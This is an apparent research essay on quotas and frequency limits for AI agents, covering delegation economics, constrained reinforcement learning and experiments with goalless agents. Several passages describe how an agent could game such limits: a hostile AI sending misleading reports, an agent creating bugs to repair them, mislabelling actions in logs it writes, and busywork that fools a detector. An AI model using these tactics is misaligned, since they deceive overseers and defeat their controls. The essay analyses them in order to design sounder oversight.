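Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, asked which scheme is best when the principal doesn't know the agent's bias. The principal knows how the cases are distributed and judges each scheme by its average payoff with the worst agent the principal might have hired. The best scheme depends on what the principal and agent can be assumed to agree about.

Suppose a teacher sees all the students' work before grading any of it. She and the school both want better students to get higher grades, but she may otherwise be biased in any way. The best scheme is then for her to rank the students and for the school to give the top tenth an A, the next group an A-minus, and so on.

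If a grader must grade each student before seeing the next, she can't rank them. She can still use a sequential quota, which is a fixed list of grades that she crosses off as she assigns them. A sequential quota needs a stronger assumption about preferences (a quadratic loss), because she has to compare the current student with students she hasn't seen. Two graders can agree that better work deserves a better grade and still disagree about whether to give the last A to a middling student or save it for a later one.

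When the teacher's bias is a constant shift up or down, the school can give the teacher more freedom and fix only the class average, say at 3.0. Frankel calls this a budget, using the word more narrowly than in "behavioral budget". The fixed average works badly with a teacher who likes to give everyone a B, since a class full of Bs averages 3.0.

In a 2011 draft, Frankel calculates what each scheme is worth to the principal in a simple case, where each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 and the principal wants the action to match it. In the table, 0% is what the principal gets by deciding without the agent, and 100% is what it would get by knowing everything the agent knows.

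| Scheme | Two decisions | Three decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, all cases seen first | 33% | 50% |
| Quota, one case at a time | 19% | 31% |
| Fixed total, all cases seen first | 50% | 67% |
| Fixed total, one case at a time | 25% | 39% |

All of these approach 100% as the number of decisions grows. With only two or three decisions, a quota leaves most of what the agent knows unused.

A rigid quota can beat every more flexible scheme because the principal is preparing for a very wide range of possible agents. If a scheme leaves any leeway over how often each action occurs, some extreme agent will use that leeway to serve its bias, whatever the cases look like. The principal therefore loses nothing in the worst case by fixing the frequencies itself. Frankel compared quotas with every scheme that relies only on the agent's reports, but he left out schemes that reward measured results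 because he assumed that the principal can't use them. He judged the schemes by the principal's payoff and did not measure harm separately.

The assumptions also leave out some agents that would worry a safety researcher. Frankel's results extend to an agent that cares only about its own actions, not merit, but only because he assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. A real indifferent agent might instead investigate the first 20 proposals in the pile.

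Unequal stakes also cause problems. If some proposals are five times as large as others, and the agent's taste for investigating grows with size, b counts five times as much for the large proposals, and the agent fills its quota of 20 with them. The foundation could limit the total size of the proposals investigated instead of their number, and b would cancel again. For more general preferences, Frankel finds that the principal has to choose some actions partly at random, which would be an odd requirement for a school or a foundation.

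### When some of the work can't be measured

A quota is useful only if the principal can count the actions it covers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which part of the work cannot be counted. Its leading example is paying teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would draw effort away from teaching writing and creative thinking. It also mentions a 1989 case of reward hacking, in which a South Carolina teacher gave her students test answers to improve her own rating.

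In one model of a home-remodeling job, the contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the homeowner can't. The job is worthless without some care. The best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. An hour of either kind of work is equally tiring, so any such bonus would lead the contractor to spend every hour on finishing on time. On a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to favor either kind of work and will divide the hours as the homeowner asks.

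This is probably the best economic argument for Tuesday's instruction over Monday's. The test score corresponds to the bonus for speed, and an agent with no score to pursue might divide its time that night as the team asks. But the argument holds only if the agent does a reasonable amount of work without a reward and doesn't mind how it divides that work. A coding model trained to pass tests may not meet the second condition.

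Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain when an employer should forbid activities outright. Suppose an hour of an employee's main work is worth $20 to the firm, and t hours a week on some side activity are worth 40√t dollars to the employee. The employee keeps at it until another hour there is worth no more than an hour's pay for the main work:

20/√t = hourly reward.

If the firm pays an employee the full $20 that each extra hour of main work is worth, the employee spends one hour a week on the side activity, gaining $40 while the main work loses $20, so the firm should allow it. If the firm can only measure performance poorly and pays $5 for each extra hour of main work, the employee spends 16 hours a week on the side activity, gaining $160 while the main work loses $320. The firm should then ban the activity, even though the activity itself hasn't changed. Bans make more sense the harder it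 is to reward the main work, and it can make sense to ban activities that would be valuable in small amounts.

It would be better still to allow just one hour, but Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the employer can't enforce that. They point out that an office can forbid personal phone calls much more easily than it can limit them to 2% of working hours. Their theory therefore supports "delete nothing" much better than it supports an 80/20 split. They do compare rewards for measured work with fixed pay and limits, but they evaluate both by the combined gains of employer and worker. The evidence they cite from practice is also about how firms organize work, not about harm. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent ones, where individual sales were hard to measure.

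### From employees to AI agents

None of Frankel's agents wants the principal to fail, but Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that might. In one example, a designer knows that a treatment helps 40% of patients. The designer gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each treated wrongly. An attribute splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, but the designer doesn't know how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports this relationship, and its report must agree with the known 40%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an honest AI earns the designer an average of 0.4 per patient. In the same case, a hostile AI can report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. The report passes the check because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer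 then treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient.

The proposed remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI may use only an attribute that separates 1% of all patients from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. Letting it influence more patients improves the best possible outcome but also increases the harm it could do. The limit is weaker where about half the patients need treatment, because the AI can then get the other 99% treated instead. This is a theoretical result about how much discretion to grant, and it doesn't test whether a better objective would help. But it includes the harm a hostile AI could do, which the older papers mostly leave out.

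A quota on actions limits damage in a similar way. Without a quota, an agent that wants the foundation to fail would investigate every proposal with a negative v, for a total loss of 3,160. With a quota of 20, it would pick the 20 worst, for a loss of 1,390. The quota limits how many bad choices the agent can make even when it can't be trusted to sort the cases well, but it guarantees the right choices only if the agent's bias is of the right kind.

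An AI that triages 10,000 bug reports might come close to satisfying the theory's other conditions. The reports are numerous, fairly similar and mostly independent, and the team has records of how many past reports were real. Tuesday's overnight agent fits them much less well. Rewriting one module changes which job is worth doing next, and the jobs differ greatly in size. The agent also makes its decisions in sequence, and Jackson and Sonnenschein extend their theorem to such decisions only for agents that care about later decisions almost as much as the present one. An agent that cares mainly about the present will use up its allowance on whatever comes first.

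How well must the team know the right frequency? For a single agent, Ball and Kattwinkel show that a suitable quota keeps the average error within

(number of types − 1) × (distance between the quota and the actual frequencies).

They calculate that a doctor with 100 patients, under a particular prescription quota, would give the wrong medication to at most five on average. If the doctor has many patients and the quota underestimates the need by one percentage point, fewer than 2% get the wrong medication, so small mistakes in the quota are tolerable. But if the designer knows only that the frequencies lie somewhere in a range, no way of linking the decisions gets all of them nearly right across that range, however many decisions there are. Quotas still offer the best guarantee available. The team can estimate the share of real bugs from its records, but it has nothing comparable for judging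 whether new ideas deserve 20% of a night.

The agent may also change how often different problems arise. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about an AI's beliefs and values. In its model of "reach", an agent's capabilities can alter the distribution of problems it faces. For example, a coding agent that must repair 20 bugs a night could, in principle, introduce bugs and then repair them to meet its quota.

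Letting the agent skip any case where the quota would force a bad choice can undermine the quota. Jackson and Sonnenschein allow people to withdraw from the whole arrangement but not from single decisions, because in some settings a person could lie selectively and then opt out of the decisions where the lie would hurt them. An AI agent that is allowed to decline any task it is unsure about is safer in other ways, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will report honestly.

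A more basic problem is that the agent may be able to relabel its actions. A teacher can't disguise an A as a B, because the registrar records the grade, but an AI agent often writes the log that the scaffold uses to count its actions. The foundation's agent could bundle five proposals into one "investigation", or investigate a sixth and call it background reading. With categories as vague as "consolidation" and "new ideas", the agent could satisfy an 80/20 quota mostly by choosing how to label its actions. Training an agent to keep to such a ratio requires solving the same measurement problem.

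The principal can avoid some of this by counting its own actions instead of the agent's. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) considers a decision-maker who fixes in advance how often to take each action, whatever evidence an interested party supplies. Such quota rules remain optimal even when the decision-maker doesn't know the party's preferences or what evidence it could produce. For a coding agent, the team could have a reviewer approve exactly five of every 100 deletions the agent requests. If the scaffold blocks every unapproved deletion, the agent couldn't pass off a deletion as something else, though it could still bundle several deletions into one request.

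Even a quota that works as intended only ensures a good average. Frankel's guarantee covers the worst possible agent, but it still averages over the cases that agent happens to meet, so a single night can go badly. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem, the share of wrong decisions shrinks as the agent makes more decisions, but the number of wrong decisions can keep growing. At the rates in the earlier example, an error of one standard deviation means 4 wrong decisions in 100, and 40 in 10,000. Those mistakes are acceptable if each one means that somebody spends an hour on a harmless bug report. If a single mistake could erase the customers' data, the team should set the quota for that action at zero and have the scaffold enforce it.

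## Training an agent to keep to a ratio

Unlike an employer, the developers of an AI agent can train it until it respects a quota. But reinforcement learning normally pushes a score as high as possible, and an agent that spent as much time as possible on new ideas would violate an instruction to spend 20% of its time on them.

### Turning a share into a constraint

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, which earns a reward R(s, a) and determines how likely each next state is. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* sets out the theory of a variant in which actions also have costs, and the agent must keep the expected total cost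 within a limit d:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

A cost can be anything from fuel to wear on a robot's joints, so a designer may not know what number to choose for d. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) mentions researchers who first had to train an agent without limits to find the range of its costs. Roy and colleagues avoid this by using only indicator costs, which are 1 at any step where a given behavior occurs and 0 at every other step.

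The visitation distribution shows why this helps. It gives, for each state and action, the share of its steps that an agent following π spends in that state taking that action. Write this share as x(s, a). The average of an indicator cost C is then

sum over all s and a of x(s, a) × C(s, a),

which is simply the probability that the behavior is occurring at a randomly chosen step. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and stands in lava on 13 of them, the figure is 0.013. The limit is therefore always a frequency between 0 and 1, whatever the behavior. A minimum share fits the same form, because "explore on at least 20% of steps" means the same as "do something else on at most 80%".

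### Raising and lowering the multiplier

The most common way to train an agent under such a limit is to combine the reward and the cost into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative, is the price the agent pays for each unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates. First, the training program improves the policy a little, using R − λC as the reward. Then it measures how often the behavior occurred and adjusts the price:

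new λ = old λ + step size × (frequency − limit), or zero if that is negative.

While the agent breaks the limit, λ rises and the penalty for the behavior grows. When the agent stays within the limit with room to spare, λ falls and the main reward counts for more again. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier.

Suppose that an agent earns 1 for each step of exploiting, meaning that it does what already works, and 0.4 for each step of exploring, and that it must explore on at least 20% of its steps. If it explores on a share p of them, its average reward is 1 − 0.6p. The best it can do within the limit is p = 0.2, for an average of 0.88. With the multiplier included, the expression to maximize is

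1 − 0.6p + λ(p − 0.2) = (1 − 0.2λ) + (λ − 0.6)p.

Here λ works as a bonus for exploring. The agent does best by never exploring when λ is below 0.6 and by always exploring when it is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, the two activities give the same reward with the bonus included, and this is the multiplier at the solution. It is also the rate at which raising the minimum lowers the best average, so raising it from 20% to 21% would lower that average by 0.006.

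A fixed bonus for exploring can't replace the constraint. With a bonus of 0.5 the agent would never explore, and with a bonus of 0.7 it would always explore. Even a bonus of exactly 0.6 wouldn't produce 20%, because every share of exploring would then give the same total reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice averages zero whatever she does, but if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. Similarly, every policy looks equally good when the multiplier λ is 0.6, but λ stays there only if the agent explores on 20% of its steps.

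The agent therefore needs a mixed policy as well as a constraint. It could explore with probability 0.2 on each step or, if it can count, explore on every fifth step. A reward could produce the second pattern only if it depended on the count. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that a fixed reward for each state and action can't express goals of this kind, which concern the visitation distribution. An 80/20 instruction is therefore different in kind from a per-step score, even though the training program turns it into a series of changing scores.

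Another difficulty is that the multiplier can make the agent alternate between never exploring and always exploring. Suppose the step size is 0.5, λ starts at zero, and in each round the agent takes only the action that scores higher, exploiting if there is a tie. While it exploits, it falls short of the minimum by 0.2 each round, so λ rises by 0.1 a round until it reaches 0.7. The agent then explores for the whole round, exceeding the minimum by 0.8, and λ drops to 0.3. After that, the agent repeats a cycle of four rounds of exploiting and one of exploring. Over time it explores exactly 20% of the time and averages 0.88, but a developer who stopped training and kept the latest policy would have an agent that either always explores or never does.

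In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved that the usual methods can fail on problems like this. Their remedy is to show the agent the multipliers and keep updating them after training, while the agent works. An agent that fell behind on exploring would then see the bonus for exploring rise. Many practical methods instead train a policy that chooses at random and change it gradually. The policy can settle on a mixture, but this isn't guaranteed.

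### Lava, markers and 343 failed rewards

Roy and colleagues, several of whom did the work at the game company Ubisoft, wanted a better way to design computer-controlled video game characters. In their main test environment, Arena, an agent has to reach a green tile. It earns a reward of 1 for arriving and small rewards for getting closer. The designers also wanted it to keep a marker in view 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

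The researchers first tried to train these habits with ordinary reward design, subtracting a fixed penalty at every step that broke a rule. The agent ignores the rules if the penalties are too small and neglects the task if they are too large. They tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

With only the marker rule, this took seven runs. Every agent kept the rule, and many also did well at the task. Adding the lava rule required 49 runs, and only two produced an agent that kept both rules and did well at the task. In one, the penalties were 0.1 for losing sight of the marker and 2 for lava, and in the other they were 0.25 and 1. With all three rules, none of the 343 runs succeeded.

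The constrained method needs no search over penalties because it adjusts the multipliers automatically. Roy and colleagues added two more limits, allowing the agent to be off the ground for at most 40% of steps and above a speed limit for at most 1%. The agent learned to reach its goal while keeping each of the five limits when they were imposed one at a time, but when all five were imposed together, it kept the limits and failed at the task entirely. It had found a routine that satisfied every limit, and it could hardly begin to improve at the task without breaking some of them.

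Part of the reason lay in a safeguard that the researchers had added to keep training stable. If an agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a limit, an ordinary multiplier keeps growing and eventually causes huge, destructive changes to the policy. They therefore made all the weights add up to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

where training adjusts the numbers z, a₀ belongs to the main reward, and the main reward gets whatever weight the multipliers leave over. To test this, they gave an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, and then replaced it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers the agent's performance collapsed, whereas with normalized ones training stayed stable. But normalization also means that while an agent is breaking several limits, almost no weight is left for the task.

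They solved this by making success at the task another constraint, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. This "bootstrap constraint" has its own multiplier, which the program uses as the weight on the main reward whenever it is larger than the leftover weight. With this change, the agent learned early in training to reach the goal and later brought its behavior within the limits. By the end of training, it satisfied all five limits and the success requirement.

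The method also worked in OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, tunnels and pads that throw the agent into the air. The agent had four limits there, including a stricter one of 0.1% for lava, and a success requirement of only 80%. Training took up to 50 million steps, compared with 10 million for the five limits in Arena.

In these experiments, frequency limits did much better than a detailed objective, but the comparison isn't even. Each agent in the penalty search trained for 3 million steps, while the agents with five limits trained for 10 million. The search was also coarse, with seven widely spaced values per penalty, and an experienced designer might choose better ones. Still, the 343 runs used about a billion steps in total and produced nothing usable, so frequency limits probably do save effort.

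On safety, Roy and colleagues measured how often a simulated character broke the designer's rules, but not reward hacking or how much harm a violation would do. Their method also lets the agent break its limits freely while it learns. In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Roy argues that specifying behavior with constraints also makes exploitative behavior less likely, because designers have to think more carefully about what they want. He recommends constraints as the default way to specify a task, but acknowledges that they lengthen each training run and that some behavior may not reduce to a yes-or-no test.

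The failure with five limits matters just as much to anyone hoping to replace goals with budgets. When the limits outweighed the task, the agent obeyed them but was useless, and the researchers fixed this by giving the goal more weight.

### Frequency limits for language models

Roger Girgis, who worked on the Arena experiments, has since helped bring the method to language models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adapts a popular training algorithm in which a model produces a group of answers to the same prompt and learns from how many standard deviations each answer scores above or below the group's average. If developers add up the reward and penalties before dividing by the standard deviation, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of everything else. Girgis and colleagues instead divide each part by its own standard deviation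 before adding them.

The researchers first tried this on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava, or letting its battery run low, at most 1% of the time. Under the older calculation, violations quickly fell to almost zero and stayed there, but under the new one they rose toward the 1% allowed, because taking a few risks helped the agent reach the goal. They count this as an improvement, and for this task it was, but it also means that a designer should expect a well-trained agent to use its whole allowance.

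In their most relevant experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model, which takes in images and text, to plan four seconds of a car's movement at a time. The main reward was for progress, comfort and similar qualities. The limits required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. For comparison, they trained other copies with fixed weights on the same four components, either equal or tuned to the model's initial weaknesses. The table shows the results on difficult real scenes, as percentages.

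| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3 | 78.9 | 97.8 | 83.6 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8 | 66.1 | 90.0 | 95.4 |
| Tuned fixed weights | 93.2 | 76.5 | 97.1 | 89.0 |
| Limits of 99% | 95.7 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 79.6 |

Both sets of fixed weights taught the model to get further along its route by driving worse, while the limits did the opposite. An all-or-nothing score, which fell to zero after any serious violation, also did poorly, with 89.7% of cases free of at-fault collisions. The researchers attribute this to the score teaching the model very little once it has made one mistake. An older constrained algorithm kept 98.6% of cases free of at-fault collisions and had a similar overall score to the new one, so most of the benefit seems to come from having limits at all.

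This is unusually direct evidence because it compares frequency limits with fixed weights and measures something close to harm. Still, the model missed all three targets on the test scenes, and the frequencies it had learned to meet in familiar conditions changed in unfamiliar ones. In a second set of synthetic scenes, where the car started out of position and had to recover, it avoided at-fault collisions in only 85.3% of cases and stayed on the drivable area in 83.0%.

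The same happened with school mathematics problems. Girgis and colleagues rewarded models for short answers while requiring most answers to be correct. The models met every limit on the training problems, but on new problems a 3-billion-parameter model required to get 90% right got 80.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter model required to get 95% right got 88.7%. The larger model was still more accurate than a method without such limits, whose answers were half as long but only 76.8% correct.

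"Be correct 95% of the time" has the same mathematical form as "look at the marker 90% of the time", but it specifies a result rather than conduct, so it is not a behavioral budget. "Avoid at-fault collisions" is also mostly about a result, while "stay on the drivable area" is closer to a rule of conduct. An indicator cost can count either results or conduct, so evidence that constrained training works is only partly evidence for behavioral budgets.

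Developers can also apply the method to an agent's instructions without changing the model. In *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026), one language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of another, which handled customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The limits covered how often the agent asked for a human colleague, how many unnecessary tool calls it made, and how long its instructions were. The program used a multiplier for each limit to rank the candidate instructions, and showed the multipliers to the rewriting model so that it could concentrate on the worst violations.

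The method found instructions that met every limit in all six combinations of three businesses and two models. Competing methods that used a fixed score, or looked for good trade-offs without thresholds, did so in at most one case. In one of the six cases, the agent again used nearly all it was allowed, with excess tool use of 104.9% against a limit of 105%.

Dong and colleagues also trained some agents directly with fixed penalties and ran into the same dilemma as before. Under strict penalties, a 32-billion-parameter model kept every limit but solved none of the airline tasks, down from 15% before training, and 2.5% of the telephone company's tasks, down from 25%. The study measured costs and compliance more than safety, and Dong and colleagues warn that the method does not replace hard safeguards on irreversible or high-stakes actions.

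None of these experiments trained an open-ended agent to divide its night 80/20. Most of the limits capped things the designers didn't want, and none of the experiments required a minimum share of a vaguely defined activity such as having new ideas.

### Where a trained ratio falls short

All of these agents still had a main objective, and a frequency limit doesn't correct flaws in that objective. If the reward of 1 for exploiting comes from passing tests, and the agent has learned to cheat on them, it can keep cheating for 80% of its steps. The mathematics doesn't require a main reward, so a designer could set it to zero and ask only for a policy that meets the limits. But then every such policy is equally good, including the useless routine from Arena.

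Each limit also needs a reliable detector, which is easy to build for lava but not for new ideas. Suppose a detector misclassifies one exploiting step in ten as exploring. The agent then needs to explore on only about 11% of its steps to register 20%. The agent might also find a kind of busywork that the detector counts as exploring and that earns 0.9 per step. Filling its quota with this busywork would raise its average from 0.88 to 0.98, so training would steer it toward the busywork. When Dong and colleagues added random errors to their measurements of cost, the resulting instructions broke at least one limit in two of the three businesses.

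As with the economists' quotas, an agent that keeps to its ratio on average may be far from it in any single run. Tuesday's agent could meet its 20% by spending a fifth of every night on new ideas, or by spending every fifth night entirely on them. With the second schedule, it might do a lot of damage on the fifth night. Token limits can have the same weakness. *LACONIC* (2026), for example, trains a model to meet an average length, so that a hard problem can get a longer answer than an easy one.

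Designers can write stricter constraints. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) limits the probability that a run exceeds its budget. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) has the agent track its costs so far and penalizes every run that exceeds the limit. With an infinite penalty, the best policy never exceeds the limit, but a trained network only approximates that policy.

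Rare and serious events are the hardest case. A rule to avoid something 99% of the time still permits it in 1% of steps or 1% of runs, depending on which the designer counts. If each action independently had a 1% chance of deleting something important, a run of 100 actions would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. A lower limit helps only if violations are common enough to measure. In Arena, the program updated its multipliers from the latest 2,000 steps, in which a 1% frequency means about 20 violations. An event that happens once in a million steps would appear in only about one batch in 500, and in every other batch the multiplier would stay at zero or fall.

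A limit of zero doesn't solve this, because the agent would still have to commit violations for the multiplier to rise. Those violations are acceptable in a simulator but not on a live database.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) shows that training an agent to keep to a limit can work far less well than enforcing the limit. The agent controls a machine and chooses how long to wait before each new action, and waiting too long is dangerous. One version was trained with a multiplier and a violation limit of 1%. In another, a separate safety check overrode the agent's choice whenever it predicted a violation, so this version had no violations by construction. The first version ended training with an average violation rate of 43% when balancing a pendulum, though the rate varied enormously between training runs, and 59% when flying a small quadrotor. Even its best checkpoints had violation rates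 of about 8% and 35%, although they acted more often than the agent with the safety check.

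## Effort ratios for agents that choose their own work

Tuesday's team wrote the 80/20 ratio into its agent's instructions, rather than training the agent to keep to it, and left the agent to find its own work. The effect of such an instruction depends on what the agent would have done without it, which researchers have begun to study by giving agents no task.

### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle the agent wrote a note to itself, and the scaffold started the next cycle with that note and the earlier history. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who gave minimal replies. It couldn't run code or act on anything outside the experiment. Its prompt read, in part, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

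Each run settled into one of three kinds of activity. Some agents gave themselves projects, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some philosophized about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

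In one run, o3 studied how ants find food and invented a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It then wrote a simulation it couldn't run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. In another run, Gemini predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and redesigned the experiment.

The consistency is striking, but each model was run only three times, with settings that kept randomness low. Grok was the only model to show all three patterns, even though its randomness was set to the minimum. The prompt also gave the agent some direction by describing it as "designed for continuous exploration".

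Szeider reports that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. This is the study's closest thing to a safety result, and it's mildly reassuring because the agents could have asked the operator. But zero cases in 18 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, and an agent that can only take notes and send messages has few ways to do harm.

The small model that Nachkov and colleagues tested did have files to change, and its main problem was repetition. It explored its environment only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same files. When it failed to record that it had finished a task, it would set itself the same task in the next run. Users could steer it toward more novel tasks, but it didn't save their feedback, so the effect soon wore off. An effort ratio also depends on memory, because an agent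 with no record of its week can't check whether it has spent 20% of that time on new ideas.

Some agents barely work without a task. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes ten models in public-service scenarios, with records to read and, in most conditions, no assigned task. Of the open-ended runs, 80.3% were idle, and only 18.7% produced anything or took up a self-chosen task. With an explicit task, 86.0% of runs produced something. The agents said they needed an instruction in 32.4% of the open-ended scenario runs, compared with 1.2% in a sandbox with no context. A team's codebase is also full of context, so Tuesday's agent might spend the night reading files and waiting for instructions, which would leave very little work for an 80/20 ratio to divide.

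### From trivial edits to sprawl

Ou started with a much more structured system, a pipeline of four agents that ran for a week. A strategist set goals, an executor wrote the code, a tester checked it, and a documenter recorded what the others had done. The pipeline kept producing changes, but they became trivial. By the end, the agents were renaming variables, reformatting logs, and fixing a case that would never arise. The strategist never proposed a change that required rethinking the design, such as moving the system to the cloud.

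To explain this, Ou cites a 1991 paper by the organizational theorist James March, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. March argued that organizations drift from exploring toward exploiting what already works, because exploiting brings quicker and more certain returns. An organization that does more of whatever has worked recently will therefore tend to explore less, even when exploring would be better in the long run.

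The basic argument for a minimum share of exploration is that a few early failures can make a company abandon new ideas that are worth pursuing. Suppose that refining an existing product always earns 1, while a new idea earns 20 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. New ideas earn 2 on average, but a company that tries five of them has a 59% chance of seeing all five fail. If it then gives up, it never finds out that it was wrong, and as it gets better at refining with practice, new ideas look even worse by comparison. A rule that reserved 20 of every 100 projects for new ideas would give it an 88% chance of at least one success among those 20.

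In the pipeline, every cycle had to end with code ready to merge. Ou points out that an agent had no way to propose that everyone stop for three weeks and reconsider the architecture.

Ou then removed the documenter and later the tester. The remaining two agents ran for more than 500 iterations, and the code grew to 60,000 or 70,000 lines. The strategist eventually called the application "massive" and ordered a large reorganization, after which the application stopped working altogether. Later cycles gradually repaired it, though many hidden faults remained.

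The last step was a single agent with no goal. For 42 rounds, it chose something to do, did it, restarted, and chose again based on what it had left behind. Claude always built the Game of Life and Codex always built a to-do list, though the programming language sometimes changed. By the end, both codebases were close to unmaintainable. Claude had put tens of thousands of lines into one file, while Codex had divided its application into separate parts so early that the connections between them were hard to trace.

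Ou next tested the 80/20 guideline, which asked for roughly the same split as Tuesday's instruction. Ou ran Claude with and without it, from the same starting point and for the same number of rounds. Without the guideline, Claude kept adding features to its simulator, such as a new display mode or a statistics panel, and developed none of them very far. With it, Claude pursued one subject in depth. It went from the Game of Life to more complex simulations in the same family, used more advanced mathematics, and began to simulate continuous space instead of a grid.

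### Was it the ratio?

This is the only experiment here that gave a coarse ratio to an agent with no goal, and its result is encouraging. But it involved one model, and the difference between "broad" and "deep" work was Ou's own judgment. The account doesn't include the number of runs in each condition, the share of effort Claude actually spent on exploring, or any measure of safety. It also leaves out whether the guided code was easier to maintain, as one would expect from spending 80% of the time on consolidation.

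Ou acknowledges several limitations, including that the experiments didn't control the randomness of the models' output or try a different kind of environment. The models worked on a computer with a terminal, which already suggests writing code.

A more serious problem is that the guideline contained advice as well as numbers. An agent told to consolidate existing work will probably add fewer features and develop them further, whether the figure is 80% or 60%. March's argument also concerns organizations that explore too little, like the four-agent pipeline, but Ou didn't try the guideline on that pipeline. The goalless agent had been exploring too much, so the 80% probably helped it more than the 20% did.

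The most informative control would tell the agent to consolidate most of the time and occasionally try something new, without giving a ratio. If the agent's work deepened in the same way, the exact ratio would have made no difference. Researchers could also try ratios of 50/50 and 20/80 to see whether the work changed in proportion.

A placebo would help too, such as an equally long instruction to begin each round with a summary. Some evidence suggests it would do little. In *Read and Ignore*, a prompt that named the relevant files but left the task open hardly changed what agents did. With the prompt, 19% of runs produced something, compared with 17% without it. To compare a budget with an objective, researchers would need another group of agents with a detailed goal, such as a specification for a simulator. They should also log deletions, network requests and other side effects in every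 group.

Somebody would then have to measure the shares. Ou has published the code from these runs with its full history of changes, so a reader who didn't know which run was which could label each change as consolidation or exploration. But 42 rounds are too few to tell similar ratios apart. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of exploring in each round, independently of the others. The number of exploring rounds averages 8.4, with a standard deviation of

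√(42 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.6,

so anything from 4 to 13 would be unremarkable. That is a range of 10% to 31%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an agent that explores 20% of the time and one that explores 30% of the time, researchers would need about 290 rounds of each, or seven runs of 42.

### Shares set in code

Better measurements come from program search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score. The search software picks one or more earlier programs, prompts the model for a new version, and tests the result. Because the software controls when to explore, it can set the share of exploration directly instead of relying on the model to keep to it.

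In the system that *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes, an exploring step starts from a randomly chosen program and asks the model for something different. An exploiting step favors programs with high scores and asks for refinements. OpenEvolve, an older system, explores in a fixed 30% of steps by default. The newer one adjusts the share as it goes:

share = 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G).

Here G is a running average of the squared relative improvements in the score, and the formula omits a tiny constant. The share rises to 70% when the search stalls and G falls to zero, and it drops toward 10% when the score is improving very quickly.

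To test this, the researchers replaced the adjustable share with a fixed 30/70 split and changed nothing else. On one task, packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, the average result over three runs fell from 2.629 to 2.591. On the other task, designing a filter for a noisy signal, the average score fell from 0.718 to 0.681.

Neither difference is very convincing. The circle-packing results with the fixed split had a standard deviation of 0.048, which is larger than the gap. For the signal task, *AdaEvolve* reports 0.718 in its main results as the best of three runs and 0.698 as their average, so the true gap may be only half as large. Turning off a different component, which asks a model for new strategies when the search stalls, lowered the scores far more, to 2.521 for circle packing and 0.548 for the signal task.

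The fixed share of 30% may also have been too little exploration. In a signal-processing run that the paper describes in detail, the score rose 44% in total, from 0.499 to 0.718. No single improvement could have been larger than that, so √G never exceeded 0.44, and by the published formula the exploration share never fell below 52%. For that task, the test probably compared a share that varied between 52% and 70% with one fixed at 30%. A fixed share of 60% might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

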